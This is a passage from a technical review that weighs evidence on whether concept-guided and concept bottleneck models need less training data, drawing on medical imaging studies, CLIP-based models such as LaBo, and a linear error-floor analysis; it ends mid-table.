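Wang and colleagues tested ConceptM3oE, the hybrid model discussed earlier, on 199 microscope slides from 196 patients at a children's hospital in Texas. The model sorts each slide into one of four classes: ependymoma, other low-grade tumours, other high-grade tumours, and tumours that don't come from glial cells, the brain's supporting cells.

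The full model learns ten concepts. Five describe the tissue, including how densely the cells are packed and how many are dividing. GPT-4, a language model, extracted these from written pathology reports. In a check of 20 reports, it agreed with a pathologist more than 85 per cent of the time on cell density and dead tissue, but only 70 to 75 per cent on irregular cell shapes and cell division. The other five are results of laboratory tests for particular proteins, taken from the hospital's database. Where a report didn't mention a concept, or the laboratory hadn't run a test, the training loss left out that concept.

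The baseline, PathMoE, is a network of similar design with no concept loss. Wang and colleagues trained both models five times at each of four sizes and measured performance with macro-F1. A model has a high F1 score for a class if it finds most of the slides in that class and rarely assigns other slides to it. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the four classes, with rare classes given the same weight as common ones.

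| Training slides | ConceptM3oE | PathMoE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.70 | 56.41 | 10.29 |
| 100 | 80.02 | 77.32 | 2.70 |
| 150 | 84.58 | 72.70 | 11.88 |

The gap narrowed when the models were trained on all 164 slides. A version of ConceptM3oE with only the laboratory concepts had the highest average, 81.68, and the other two models scored slightly lower.

The concept-guided model was ahead at all three reduced sizes, but the scores are very uncertain. At 50 slides, the standard deviation across the five runs was 11.73 points for ConceptM3oE and 21.99 for PathMoE. If the runs were independent, a 95 per cent interval for the difference would stretch from about −17 to +38 points. (Comparing the models split by split might narrow it.)

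The curves look noisy. PathMoE's score fell by almost five points between 100 and 150 slides, and ConceptM3oE's fell by about three points or more between 150 and 164. The gap between them was 12 points at 150 slides and nearly vanished with 14 more. Learning curves can dip for reasons other than chance, but 14 slides seem unlikely to have improved PathMoE so much, so chance is the likelier explanation.

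Small test sets probably cause much of the problem. Each has about 20 slides, and ependymomas seem to be so rare that many test sets contain only one. Wang and colleagues averaged each model's ependymoma score over ten test sets, and the averages were nearly always exact tenths, such as 0.6 or 0.2, as one would expect if the score on each set were either 0 or 1. When a test set has only one ependymoma, getting that slide right or wrong can change macro-F1 by as much as 25 points.

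The two models also had different inputs, because Wang and colleagues gave each model the inputs that had worked best for it on the full data. ConceptM3oE received the slide and a graph of how its cells are arranged. PathMoE received both of these plus the text of the pathology report, in both training and testing. ConceptM3oE used the reports only as a source of training labels. The additional text might help PathMoE, or it might make it more likely to overfit when there are only 50 slides.

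The sweep does not isolate the effect of the concept labels, because it has no run in which ConceptM3oE was trained with its concept loss switched off. In the sweep, the concept-guided versions also reached a low training loss in fewer passes through the data than PathMoE, but the different inputs could account for that too.

The advantage disappears in the main comparison, which uses ten-fold cross-validation, where each slide appears in one of ten test sets and the model trains on most of the remaining slides. PathMoE scored 0.799 and ConceptM3oE scored 0.773. The version of ConceptM3oE used in the sweep, which has all ten concepts, scored 0.747. On a second collection of 208 slides from 67 patients, PathMoE scored 0.871 and ConceptM3oE scored 0.821. But three other models without concepts scored below ConceptM3oE on both collections, so whether ConceptM3oE does better at full size depends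 on which model it is compared with.

### When the prediction has to rely on the concept scores

ConceptM3oE represents each concept by 16 numbers, which can differ between two slides even if both get the same score for that concept. A residual path adds further features from the slide. Wang and colleagues also trained versions that passed only the concept probabilities to the final classifier, as a plain bottleneck does. Macro-F1 fell from 0.749 to 0.415 with the laboratory concepts and from 0.747 to 0.368 with both kinds of concept.

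Removing the residual path but keeping the 16 numbers did little harm to the scores. Four versions without the path scored between 73.6 and 77.3 out of 100, compared with 72.2 to 76.9 for their counterparts with it. The longer representation therefore seems to keep the scores up, probably by carrying information about the tumour that the concept's name doesn't cover.

Poor training may explain some of the plain bottleneck's collapse. Strict bottlenecks are hard to train, so Wang and colleagues trained the versions without a residual path using a loss and a sampling scheme that compensate for rare classes. The plain versions seem to have had the same settings as the ordinary model.

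Wang and colleagues explain the collapse by estimating how much information each concept layer holds about the tumour class. They get 12.3 to 14.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for the ordinary model and at most 3.3 for the plain bottleneck. But no layer can hold more than ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, of information about a label with four classes, so these estimates can't be right as they stand. The estimator assumes bell-shaped distributions and was run on only about 200 slides.

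If the advantage on small training sets is real, it probably comes from the concept labels improving the network's features, since the concept scores alone predicted the tumour class badly. This explanation fits the knee results, where the multitask model achieved most of the bottleneck's gain.

### Retinal scans from a new machine

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, used an intermediate step to save data in a different way. Their system recommends one of four levels of referral urgency from optical coherence tomography scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light. A first network assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, covering normal anatomy, signs of disease and imaging artefacts. A second network makes the recommendation from the resulting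 tissue map alone.

The tissue map serves as the concept layer, although it holds far more detail than ten scores for a knee. De Fauw and colleagues trained the two networks sequentially, the first on 877 scans with hand-drawn tissue labels and the second on the first network's maps of 14,884 scans with known referral decisions. People labelled only about three of the 128 slices in each of the 877 scans, which took as much work as labelling 21 scans completely.

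On 997 test patients, the system's referral error was 5.5 per cent. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go straight from the scan to the referral, and its error was the same, so the tissue labels did not improve accuracy with this much training data. They argue that direct networks typically need millions of labelled scans, but their own did not.

The tissue map helped when the scanner changed. On scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's machine, the system got 54 referrals wrong, or 46.6 per cent, because the first network mistook unfamiliar-looking tissue for extra layers of retina. De Fauw and colleagues then labelled 527 slices from 152 of the new machine's scans and retrained the first network on scans from both machines. They left the second network unchanged and used no new referral decisions. Errors fell to 4 out of 116, or 3.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval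 of roughly 1 to 9 per cent.

Such a large drop cannot be due to chance. A smaller trial on a third machine is less convincing because it tested only 61 scans. Six newly labelled scans reduced the error rate from 16.4 to 9.8 per cent, which is a fall from ten mistakes to six.

A new scanner changes how tissue looks in the image, so g has to be learned again. The same tissue problems still need urgent care, so the hospital can keep f, the second network, which learned from 14,884 referral decisions. The hospital needs new labels only for the tissue.

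This is a real saving, but it doesn't show that the two-stage system has a better learning curve than a direct network. The article's main text doesn't report the direct network's error on the new scanner, before or after further training. A direct network trained on the old scans might also have adapted to the new scanner with a few hundred examples.

### Melanoma and hand-written rules

In the linear example earlier, most of the bottleneck's error on a small sample came from learning to detect the concepts. Writing the detectors by hand is one way to avoid that error. Gareau, Browning and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues*, did this for magnified photographs of suspicious moles.

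Their formulas measure features that dermatologists look for, such as asymmetry, the number of colours and the sharpness of the mole's edge. To find blue-grey areas, for example, the program divides each pixel's blue brightness by its red brightness and applies a threshold. The researchers wrote these rules, and no model learned the features from concept labels, so the classifier is not a concept-guided model in the sense used here. It is closer to the restricted model in the first section, which received its ten summaries ready-made.

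Gareau and colleagues began with 668 images and kept 349, 113 of melanomas and 236 of benign moles. Each run used three quarters of these, about 262, for training and the rest for testing. A set of conventional classifiers used 38 of the measurements, and the median of their predictions was the final score. The baseline was ResNet-50, a deep network pretrained on ImageNet, which took the pixels as input.

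The researchers compared AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen benign mole. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | Runs | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written measurements | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.56–0.85 |
| Deep network | 10 | 0.67 | 0.63–0.71 |

The intervals overlap. When Gareau and colleagues repeatedly drew one run of each model at random, the classifier with hand-written measurements did better in about 75 per cent of the draws.

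Even this modest lead may be overstated. The researchers chose the 38 measurements from 130 candidates because these differed significantly between melanomas and benign moles. They appear to have used all 349 images to make that choice, including the ones they later tested on. At the 5 per cent significance level, six or seven of 130 useless measurements would pass by chance, and these would then look useful on the test images too.

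The choice of images also favoured the hand-written rules. Gareau and colleagues discarded 319 images on which some of the measurements failed, for instance because of hair, ink marks or a mole that ran off the edge of the picture. The deep network could have processed these images, so in practice it would have had nearly twice as many to learn from. The study used only one training size, so it does not show how much more data a deep network would need to catch up. Gareau and colleagues call for repeating the comparison on larger datasets.

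### Skin, breast, lung and chest images

Wang, Hou and Chen (2024), in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, tested a hybrid model on four kinds of image. The model predicts labelled concepts and a few unlabelled ones that it learns during training, and uses both for the diagnosis. They compared it with a standard network using five-fold cross-validation, so each model trained on about four fifths of the images.

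| Dataset | Images | Labelled concepts | Hybrid's lead over the standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 254 | 7 | about 1.5 points |
| Moles and melanomas | 827 | 7 | 1 to 2 points |
| Lung nodules on CT scans | 2,635 | 8 | less pronounced than on the others |
| Various skin conditions | 3,230 | 22 | 3 to 7 points |

The hybrid's lead is biggest on the largest dataset, which also has about three times as many concepts as the others. If concepts mattered most when images were scarce, the lead would probably be biggest on the ultrasound images. On ultrasound, 1.5 points of accuracy correspond to only about four of the 254 images. The hybrid also contains a pretrained language network for medical text and a separate module for each concept, so the concept labels may not account for the whole lead.

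Wang, Hou and Chen also cut the training data, in steps, to as little as 10 per cent. Performance fell by 5 to 10 per cent on three of the datasets and by more on ultrasound. They conclude that the hybrid is robust with more than about 200 fully annotated images. But they describe this decline only for the hybrid. A standard network's performance might have fallen just as little, since a flat learning curve can mean that the task needs few images.

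Radiologists routinely describe lung nodules by features such as the sharpness of their edges, which makes nodules a natural test for concept-guided models. *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) found that predicting such features alongside malignancy improved malignancy classification in a dataset of 4,252 cases. This comparison, too, used only one dataset size.

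Other studies vary the number of annotations but keep the unannotated images. In *Minimum Data, Maximum Impact* (2025) and *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), only some of the scans have concept labels. *Reducing Annotation Need in Self-Explanatory Models for Lung Nodule Diagnosis* (2022) reduces the malignancy labels as well, and *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) varies the number of clinical reports used to learn each concept. These experiments are more about reducing annotation work than about having few images.

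Concept-guided models can also do much better than standard ones when images are plentiful. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) used 40,083 chest X-rays, about 32,000 of them for training. A standard Inception-v3 network averaged an AUROC of 0.683 over six diagnostic labels. Three concept bottleneck models, all using the same 11 concepts, averaged 0.736, 0.763 and 0.797.

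All three bottlenecks used the same concept detector, so the differences between them come from the second stage. For the best one, a radiologist specified which diseases can produce which findings, allowing 21 of the 66 possible links. The model estimates how likely each disease is to cause each finding and uses Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the findings. A version that had to learn all 66 links scored 0.763.

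With 32,000 images, estimating another 45 numbers should add almost no error. The radiologist's links must therefore have helped other than by reducing estimation error, perhaps by steering training away from a poor solution. The labels may explain part of the lead over the standard network, because phrase-matching rules extracted both the concepts and the diagnoses from the same written reports. This could tie the two together more closely than independent readings of the X-rays would.

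Concept-guided models do not always have an advantage at this scale, either. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 99.13 per cent for a standard network and 93.61 per cent for a concept bottleneck model on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin-lesion images. The bottleneck model used no concept labels from dermatologists. Instead, an automatic method matched the network's features to a list of concepts. The result therefore shows how much accuracy was lost by restricting a model to such concepts, but it is little evidence about the value of expert labels.

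### Comparing the evidence

Only the brain tumour study reports scores for both a concept-guided model and a concept-free baseline at several training-set sizes. Wang and colleagues used the same settings at every size, as Koh and colleagues did for the knee X-rays, so none of the studies retuned its baseline for each size. The table lists the smallest training size at which each study compared the two models, except for the new retinal scanner, where the study compared the same system before and after retraining.

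| Study | Smallest training size | Gain | Baseline | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, brain tumours | 50 slides | +10.3 points of macro-F1 | PathMoE, with report text as an extra input | Standard deviations of 11.7 and 22.0 over five runs |
| De Fauw and colleagues, original scanner | 14,884 scans with referral decisions | None | Direct network | No significant difference |
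| De Fauw and colleagues, new scanner | 152 scans with tissue labels | Error cut from 46.6% to 3.4% | Same system before retraining | 4 errors in 116; interval about 1–9% |
| Gareau and colleagues, melanoma (hand-written rules) | About 262 images | +0.04 AUROC | Pretrained ResNet-50 | Overlapping 95% intervals |
| Wang, Hou and Chen, breast ultrasound | About 203 images | About +1.5 points | Standard network | Gain equals about four images |
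| Rafferty and colleagues, chest X-rays | About 32,000 images | +0.05 to +0.11 AUROC | Inception-v3 | One figure per model |
| Hu and colleagues, skin lesions (no expert labels) | 10,015 images in the whole dataset | −5.5 points of accuracy | Standard network | One figure per model |

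## Does the advantage survive when models start from large pretrained networks?

The networks in the knee and bird experiments were pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Many newer concept-guided models start from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images paired with text. A very simple classifier on top of CLIP's features can recognise many everyday objects from a few examples. To improve on that, concepts have to add something those features lack.

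### Concepts without annotators

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, a concept bottleneck that doesn't need people to label concepts. LaBo works in five steps.

1. The researchers prompt GPT-3, a language model, to describe each class, for instance its colour or its shape, until they have 500 sentences.
2. A smaller language model splits the sentences into short phrases, and a program removes the class names, so "orange dahlia" becomes "flower".
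3. A selection procedure keeps 50 phrases per class. It favours phrases that fit the training images of only a few classes, and it avoids phrases that repeat each other.
4. CLIP scores each image on each phrase by taking the dot product of their embeddings.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the scores.

The phrases cost about 20 cents per class. They describe classes rather than individual images, as the bird attributes do after Koh and colleagues' majority vote. GPT-3 describes what a pelican looks like, and CLIP recognizes features such as "black wingtips" in images.

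The fair comparison for LaBo is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image features. An image's score on a phrase is a linear function of its embedding, so a linear layer on top of the scores is also a linear classifier on the embedding. A probe can therefore represent any classifier that LaBo can, and the two differ only in how their weights are determined.

### Results with one to sixteen images per class

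Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe on 11 datasets, including foods, birds, textures, skin lesions and satellite images. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 51.7 | 65.1 | 72.3 | 77.4 | 81.5 | 87.4 |
| LaBo | 63.4 | 68.1 | 72.1 | 76.2 | 79.1 | 85.7 |

With one image per class, LaBo leads the probe by 11.7 points. The lead falls to 3 points with two images, and the probe is ahead from four images onwards. Yang and colleagues report that LaBo is 1.5 points better on average over the six training sizes, but without the one-image result, the probe leads by half a point on average.

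LaBo's 11.7-point advantage saves less than one image per class, since a probe with two images per class is more accurate than LaBo with one. That saving could still matter for a disease with a single recorded case, but a second photograph of a common subject, such as a pelican, is usually easy to find.

Both models also had more labelled data than the table shows. With one image per bird species, the training set has 200 photographs, but the researchers tuned both models on a separate set of 2,000. LaBo may have benefited more, because it had several settings to tune while the probe had one, and the researchers also used the 2,000 photographs to choose which version of the trained LaBo model to keep.

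LaBo's lead with one image per class varied widely. It was ahead by 29 points on CIFAR-10 and by 23 on both CIFAR-100 and foods, but by only 6 or 7 on birds, and it was 6 points behind on flowers. Yang and colleagues attributed the poor result on flowers to GPT-3, whose phrases about them were often not visual. For example, one of the main phrases for the Barberton daisy was about the city it is named after. With 16 images per class, the probe was ahead on all 11 datasets.

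### Where the one-image lead comes from

In LaBo's linear layer, the weight between a class and a phrase starts at 1 if GPT-3 produced the phrase for that class, and at 0 otherwise. So before any training, the model already chooses the class whose own 50 phrases fit the image best. The probe starts without this information and has to learn what a pelican looks like from one photograph.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this head start on a similar model, V2C-CBM. It takes its concepts from common English words and combinations of them, such as "black head", without using a language model. To choose concepts for a class, it uses CLIP to find unlabelled photographs that match the class name, then finds words that fit those photographs. He, Zhu and colleagues trained the model both with a head start like LaBo's and with random starting weights. The averages below cover nine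 datasets.

| Images per class | Linear probe | LaBo | V2C-CBM, head start | V2C-CBM, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 50.4 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 67.7 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| 4 | 72.3 | 71.5 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| 16 | 81.6 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| All | 87.0 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.7 |

On average, V2C-CBM with random starting weights is slightly worse than the probe even with one image per class, so its whole one-image lead comes from the head start. CIFAR-10 is an exception, since the random start still beats the probe there by 17 points. From four images per class onwards, the head start does a little harm. Even with it, V2C-CBM beats the probe only at one image per class.

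Yang and colleagues show the effect of LaBo's starting weights only in a plot, and conclude that these weights matter most when images are scarce. Another of their experiments supports this. They repeated the one-image ImageNet test, in which the probe scored 42.3 per cent, using smaller versions of GPT-3. LaBo scored 51.1 with the largest version and 43.1 with the smallest, so nearly all of its lead disappeared when the language model contained less information about the classes. With all the training images, LaBo scored about 84 with every version.

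Much of this knowledge comes from the class names. On flowers, He and colleagues also chose the unlabelled photographs by their resemblance to the training image rather than to the class name. Accuracy with one image per class fell from 88.4 to 77.2 per cent, below the 88.1 per cent scored by Yang and colleagues' probe. The vocabulary matters for the same reason. When He and colleagues removed all food-related words from it, accuracy on foods fell from 58.6 to 29.7 per cent with one image per class, but only from 92.8 to 86.3 per cent with the full training set.

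Neither team gave the probe a comparable start. CLIP can embed a class name as easily as a phrase, so a probe could begin with the embedding of "a photo of a pelican" as its weights for pelicans. If that probe matched LaBo, then LaBo's lead with one image per class would come from using text in general, and the descriptive concepts would have added nothing. Yang and colleagues' closest comparison is with CoOp, which keeps the class names and learns the wording around them. They ran it with 16 images per class on five datasets, using a smaller version of CLIP. LaBo and CoOp both averaged 70.1 per cent accuracy and the plain probe 72.2, but LaBo's advantage ends well before 16 images per class.

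### A restriction on the weights

LaBo also differs from the probe by passing its weights through a softmax function, which makes them all positive and makes each class's weights add up to 1. Each class is therefore a weighted average of phrases. "Webbed feet" can't have a negative weight that would make it evidence against a sparrow.

This restriction seems to matter as much as the phrases. Without the softmax, LaBo's average accuracy with one image per class fell from 63.0 to 52.7 per cent, one point above the probe. With two images per class, removing the softmax lowered accuracy to 58.0 per cent, 7 points below the probe.

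The ablation probably overstates the effect, however. With 50 phrases per class, nine of the 11 datasets have more phrases than CLIP's embedding has dimensions (768 in the version used here). The phrases can then reproduce almost any linear classifier on the embedding, so an unrestricted LaBo should come close to the probe when it has plenty of data. But with all the training images, it reached only 81.3 per cent, compared with 87.4 for the probe. The unrestricted version must have been hard to train, which could also have lowered its one-image score.

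Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's theorem favours short lists of concepts when data are scarce, because a short list leaves fewer weights to estimate. In LaBo, however, longer lists helped most when data were scarce. With one image per class, accuracy rose from 41.9 per cent with one phrase per class to 58.0 with ten and 63.0 with 50. With all the images, it rose only from 79.0 to 85.7. Longer lists can help because a model with a head start doesn't have to estimate its weights from nothing, and because an average over 50 phrases probably describes a class better than any single phrase.

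Concepts written by people did much worse. Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with CompDL on bird images. CompDL is an earlier model that scores images against human-designed descriptions and applies a linear layer to the scores. All three models below used the same smaller version of CLIP.

| Images per species | 1 | 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompDL (human-designed) | 13.6 | 33.2 | 52.6 |
| LaBo | 35.1 | 55.7 | 71.8 |
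| Linear probe | 28.4 | 55.4 | 75.5 |

CompDL scored less than half as high as the probe with one image per species, and it was still 23 points behind with all the images. Using human concepts doesn't reduce the data a model needs if it gets those concepts from CLIP and the list of concepts leaves out much of what distinguishes the classes.

### With plenty of data, the bottleneck costs little

He and colleagues also compared the models on ten complete datasets. The probe beat LaBo on nine, by 0.2 points (CIFAR-10) to 4.6 points (textures), and LaBo won on ImageNet by 0.1. V2C-CBM came slightly closer to the probe than LaBo did on most datasets. These losses are smaller than the 6 or 7 points that independent and sequential bottlenecks lost in Koh and colleagues' bird experiments.

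More recent designs have nearly closed the gap. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pool of unnamed patterns that an unsupervised method finds in a network's features. It then adds patterns to the bottleneck one at a time, choosing those that best explain where the bottleneck still disagrees with a standard classifier trained on the same features. Across six image datasets, the resulting bottleneck used 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 points less accurate than the standard classifier.

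A method like this is unlikely to need less data than a standard model, because it learns by imitating one. Stammer and colleagues note that the bottleneck inherits the weaknesses of its teacher, and that adapting the pool of patterns to a new task is harder when there is little data from that task. Their main experiments address what is lost by making a model interpretable, but they use full training sets, so they don't test learning from few examples.

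### CIFAR-10 and misleading backgrounds

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested their theory on CIFAR-10, using CLIP to extract features and GPT-4 to generate concepts. They trained on nine sample sizes from 40 to 10,000 images, with lists of 20, 30 and 50 concepts, and averaged the results over ten runs. They report that the concept models outperformed the baseline when data were scarce. Shorter lists did better on small samples and longer lists on large ones, as the theory predicts.

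The design favours the concept models because the baseline used ordinary least squares on a 512-number CLIP embedding, with no penalty on large weights. With 640 examples, the formula from the first section gives an excess error of about 4 times the noise variance for 512 features and about 0.03 times for 20. A penalty like the one in Yang and colleagues' probe would remove most of that difference.

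The other problem is how the concepts were chosen. GPT-4 proposed 200 phrases, and a filter kept those that gave the lowest error on splits of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images. If the filter used all of these images, as the description suggests, the concept model trained on 40 images also benefited from thousands of labels that the baseline did not use.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar ran further tests on birds, foods and textures. The concept model did better with fewer than about ten images per class, and the probe did better with more. LaBo showed the same pattern, but the probe overtook it with fewer images per class.

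Concepts brought larger gains in tests with misleading training images, drawn from MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by context, such as "cat with sink". In one experiment, the models learned to tell cats from dogs using 1,700 images, of which between 0 and 13 per cent showed outdoor cats or indoor dogs. The rarer these exceptions were, the more the concepts helped. They also helped when the final classifier was a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour method, so the weakness of plain least squares can't be the whole explanation.

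The researchers had checked by hand that no concept described the surroundings, and this human knowledge probably accounts for much of the gain. The experiment shows that concepts can protect a model from a misleading background, as they did with Koh and colleagues' birds. But because the number of images stayed at 1,700, it doesn't show how many fewer images a model needs with concepts.

In another 12 tests, the context of one class changed between training and testing. For instance, the training pictures might show dogs on boats and the test pictures dogs next to shelves. The concept model scored higher in all 12, usually by more than ten points and sometimes by more than 50. But each test set contained only one of the two classes, so a model that always answered "dog" would have scored 100 per cent on the dog test. A large gain may therefore partly reflect a shift towards one answer.

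A test on a third dataset, CINIC-10, avoids this problem. The models trained on 750 CIFAR-10 images and classified ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object. The concept model scored 78.8 per cent and the baseline 70.4. The baseline was probably at a disadvantage here too, since 750 examples are not many more than 512 features.

### Two other meanings of "data-efficient"

Some papers on concept models claim data efficiency without comparing their models with a standard one on small samples. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) places concepts in a curved space where general ones, such as "animal", enclose specific ones, such as "dog". It compares this model with an earlier concept bottleneck, LF-CBM, on CIFAR-100, allowing each about 20 concepts per prediction.

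| Training data | LF-CBM | Hyperbolic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 images) | 30.2 | 43.4 |
| 10% (5,000 images) | 45.9 | 54.7 |
| All (50,000 images) | 55.4 or 56.3, depending on the pretrained network | 60.9 |

With a tenth of the images, the hyperbolic model nearly matches LF-CBM trained on all of them, which is good evidence that it is the better concept model under a tight limit on concepts. But a standard model might have done better than both. Uyterlinde and colleagues report a linear probe only for the full dataset, where it scored 76.3 per cent on the same features, compared with 72.2 per cent for the hyperbolic model with no limit on concepts.

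Yang and colleagues' probe, which gives a rough idea of what a standard model can do, reached 69.7 per cent on CIFAR-100 with only 400 images. The comparison isn't fair to the hyperbolic model, because the probe used a stronger pretrained network and had no limit on concepts, but it shows how little one can infer from comparing two bottlenecks. Uyterlinde and colleagues also write that their model rivals others trained on 20 times more data. That figure refers to the images used in pretraining (20 million against 400 million), not the labelled images for the task.

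*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) uses "data-efficient" in yet another sense, to mean that the method needs few images to find its concepts. It cuts regions out of training images, such as a wing or a wheel, groups similar regions and treats each group as a concept. This takes only about 50 images per class, which on ImageNet is 96 per cent fewer than other image-based methods of finding concepts need. The classifier that uses the concepts, however, still learns from labelled images in the ordinary way. Fifty images per class is also far more than the number at which LaBo lost its lead over the probe. The bird dataset has fewer than 50 training images per species, so the method uses all of them.

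### What pretraining changes

Changing the pretrained network reduced the number of bird photographs needed for similar accuracy by about two thirds, while attribute labels had reduced it very little. Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck reached 80.1 per cent accuracy with about 24 pictures per species and their attribute labels. Yang and colleagues' linear probe, which used a large pretrained network, reached 79.6 per cent with eight pictures per species and no attribute labels. With 16 pictures per species, it reached 83.7 per cent, which is better than Koh and colleagues' standard model.

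CLIP is a larger network than the one Koh and colleagues used, and its training data probably included many captioned images of birds. Captions often mention colours, parts and materials, which are the kinds of properties people label as concepts. In effect, CLIP's pretraining included a loose form of concept supervision on a very large scale, and a linear probe uses the resulting features.

LaBo and the probe both keep CLIP's features fixed, which rules out some of the ways concept labels helped older networks. Concepts can't help the network learn better features. They also can't make a difficult optimisation problem easier, because fitting a linear probe has no poor local minima. Concepts can still restrict the weights, as LaBo's softmax does, or add information about the classes, as its head start does, but one or two labelled images per class are enough to replace most of what these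 contribute.

Pretraining helps less with images that are rare on the web. On skin lesions, the probe scored 61.7 per cent with 16 images per class and 83.2 with all 8,010 training images, so CLIP's features left a lot to learn. Yet GPT-3's phrases were little help. LaBo was 3 points ahead of the probe with one image per class, 10 points behind with two and 6 points behind with 16. (There are only seven classes, so the smallest training sets are tiny and the results jump about.)

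The phrases can't make up for features that CLIP can't recognise, because CLIP also has to detect what the phrases describe. A score for "thin white halo" is of little use if CLIP can't recognise a halo. Yang and colleagues asked annotators to look at the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a phrase. For skin lesions, the annotators, who were not dermatologists, judged that the phrase described only about 19 per cent of these images.

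An expert's labels are different, because neither a language model nor CLIP could have produced a radiologist's bone-spur score for a particular knee. The results for LaBo and V2C-CBM are therefore weak evidence about whether expert labels would still reduce the training data needed when a model starts from a modern pretrained network. Testing this would require repeating the knee experiment with such a network and giving the standard model the same features.

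## What happens when the concepts leave out something the task needs?

The Kellgren–Lawrence scale includes bone deformity, but none of the ten knee concepts describes it. If two X-rays have the same ten scores and differ only in deformity, a strict bottleneck gives them the same grade, however many X-rays it was trained on. The omission seems to reduce accuracy only slightly for knees, because the ten scores together predict the grade well. On other tasks, missing information may reduce accuracy more than the concept labels improve it.

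### The error floor

In the earlier linear example, the five concepts carried everything in the 100 inputs that mattered to the label, so the bottleneck stayed ahead of the standard model at every sample size. To see what an omission does, we can add a signal that the concepts don't carry:

Y = Cb + Xu + ε₂

The weights u are perpendicular to the columns of B, so the concepts contain none of the new signal. The new signal has variance δ, and the other variances are unchanged (σ_X² = 1, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1).

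The standard model's excess error is still (σ_C² + σ_Y²) · d/(n − d − 1), because the label is still a linear function of the inputs plus the same noise. The bottleneck's excess error rises by δ, because no choice of weights can reproduce the new signal. It also rises slightly because the missing signal behaves like extra label noise when the model fits the label weights b, so σ_Y² + δ replaces σ_Y² in the three contributions from Koh and colleagues' analysis. As n grows, all three contributions shrink to zero and the bottleneck's excess error falls to δ.

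| Training examples | Standard | Bottleneck, δ = 0.05 | Bottleneck, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.111 | 0.178 | 0.640 |
| 300 | 0.553 | 0.117 | 0.575 |
| 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.066 | 0.518 |
| 2,000 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.509 |
| 5,000 | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.503 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.502 |

With δ = 0.05, the missing signal makes up only about 2 per cent of the label's variance. The bottleneck's error is still less than a sixth of the standard model's at 200 examples, but more than four times as large at 10,000.

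To find where the curves cross, set the two errors equal. Noise in the concepts adds the same amount to both, so it cancels. If we also ignore the small error in the five label weights, what remains is

σ_Y² · d/(n − d − 1) = δ, or n ≈ d + 1 + dσ_Y²/δ.

The left side of the first equation is the standard model's error from fitting noise in the label. The bottleneck model does better as long as this error is larger than the signal its concepts miss. The approximation gives a crossover at 2,101 examples for δ = 0.05 and 301 for δ = 0.5. Solving the full equation gives about 2,010 and 291.

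The crossover comes after fewer examples when the label is less noisy. If σ_Y² is 0.1 instead of 1, the standard model overtakes a bottleneck with δ = 0.05 after about 290 examples. An omission that hardly matters when the label is noisy can therefore matter a lot when there is less noise.

Better training also lets the standard model overtake the bottleneck with fewer examples. With the best amount of shrinkage, it does so at about 1,880 examples when δ is 0.05. When δ is 0.5, its error at 200 examples is about 0.53, already below the bottleneck's 0.64. Shrinkage would help the bottleneck too, but could not reduce its error below 0.5.

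Only the part of the missing signal that the concepts can't predict counts towards δ. For instance, if deformity usually accompanies severe joint space narrowing, the narrowing score carries some of the information about deformity. Joint training can lower the floor further through concept leakage, as it did for the knee models with a single concept, but the predicted concept values then no longer mean what their names suggest.

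In practice, δ is hard to measure. A model that predicts the label from the true concepts has an error of at least σ_Y² + δ, so a high error may mean the label is noisy, a concept is missing, or both. One way to tell a noisy label from a missing concept is to check whether the image helps predict what the concepts leave unexplained.

### Adding a second path

Hybrid models try to remove the minimum error that missing concepts impose by letting information reach the label without passing through the concepts. *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (Liu, Zhang and Gu, 2025), for example, starts from the observation that performance depends significantly on how complete the predefined concepts are.

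In the linear example, suppose a hybrid first fits the bottleneck, then fits a second set of weights from the inputs to what the bottleneck leaves unexplained. If both steps use plain least squares on the same examples, the result is the standard model, by the earlier algebra that split the standard estimate into a two-stage estimate and an extra term. This hybrid removes the error floor but also loses the advantage on small samples. A hybrid differs from the standard model only if the second path is weaker than the path through the concepts.

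One way to weaken the hybrid's second path is to shrink its weights. The table below gives approximate errors for δ = 0.05 when the standard model and the hybrid's second path each have the best amount of shrinkage.

| Training examples | Standard | Bottleneck | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
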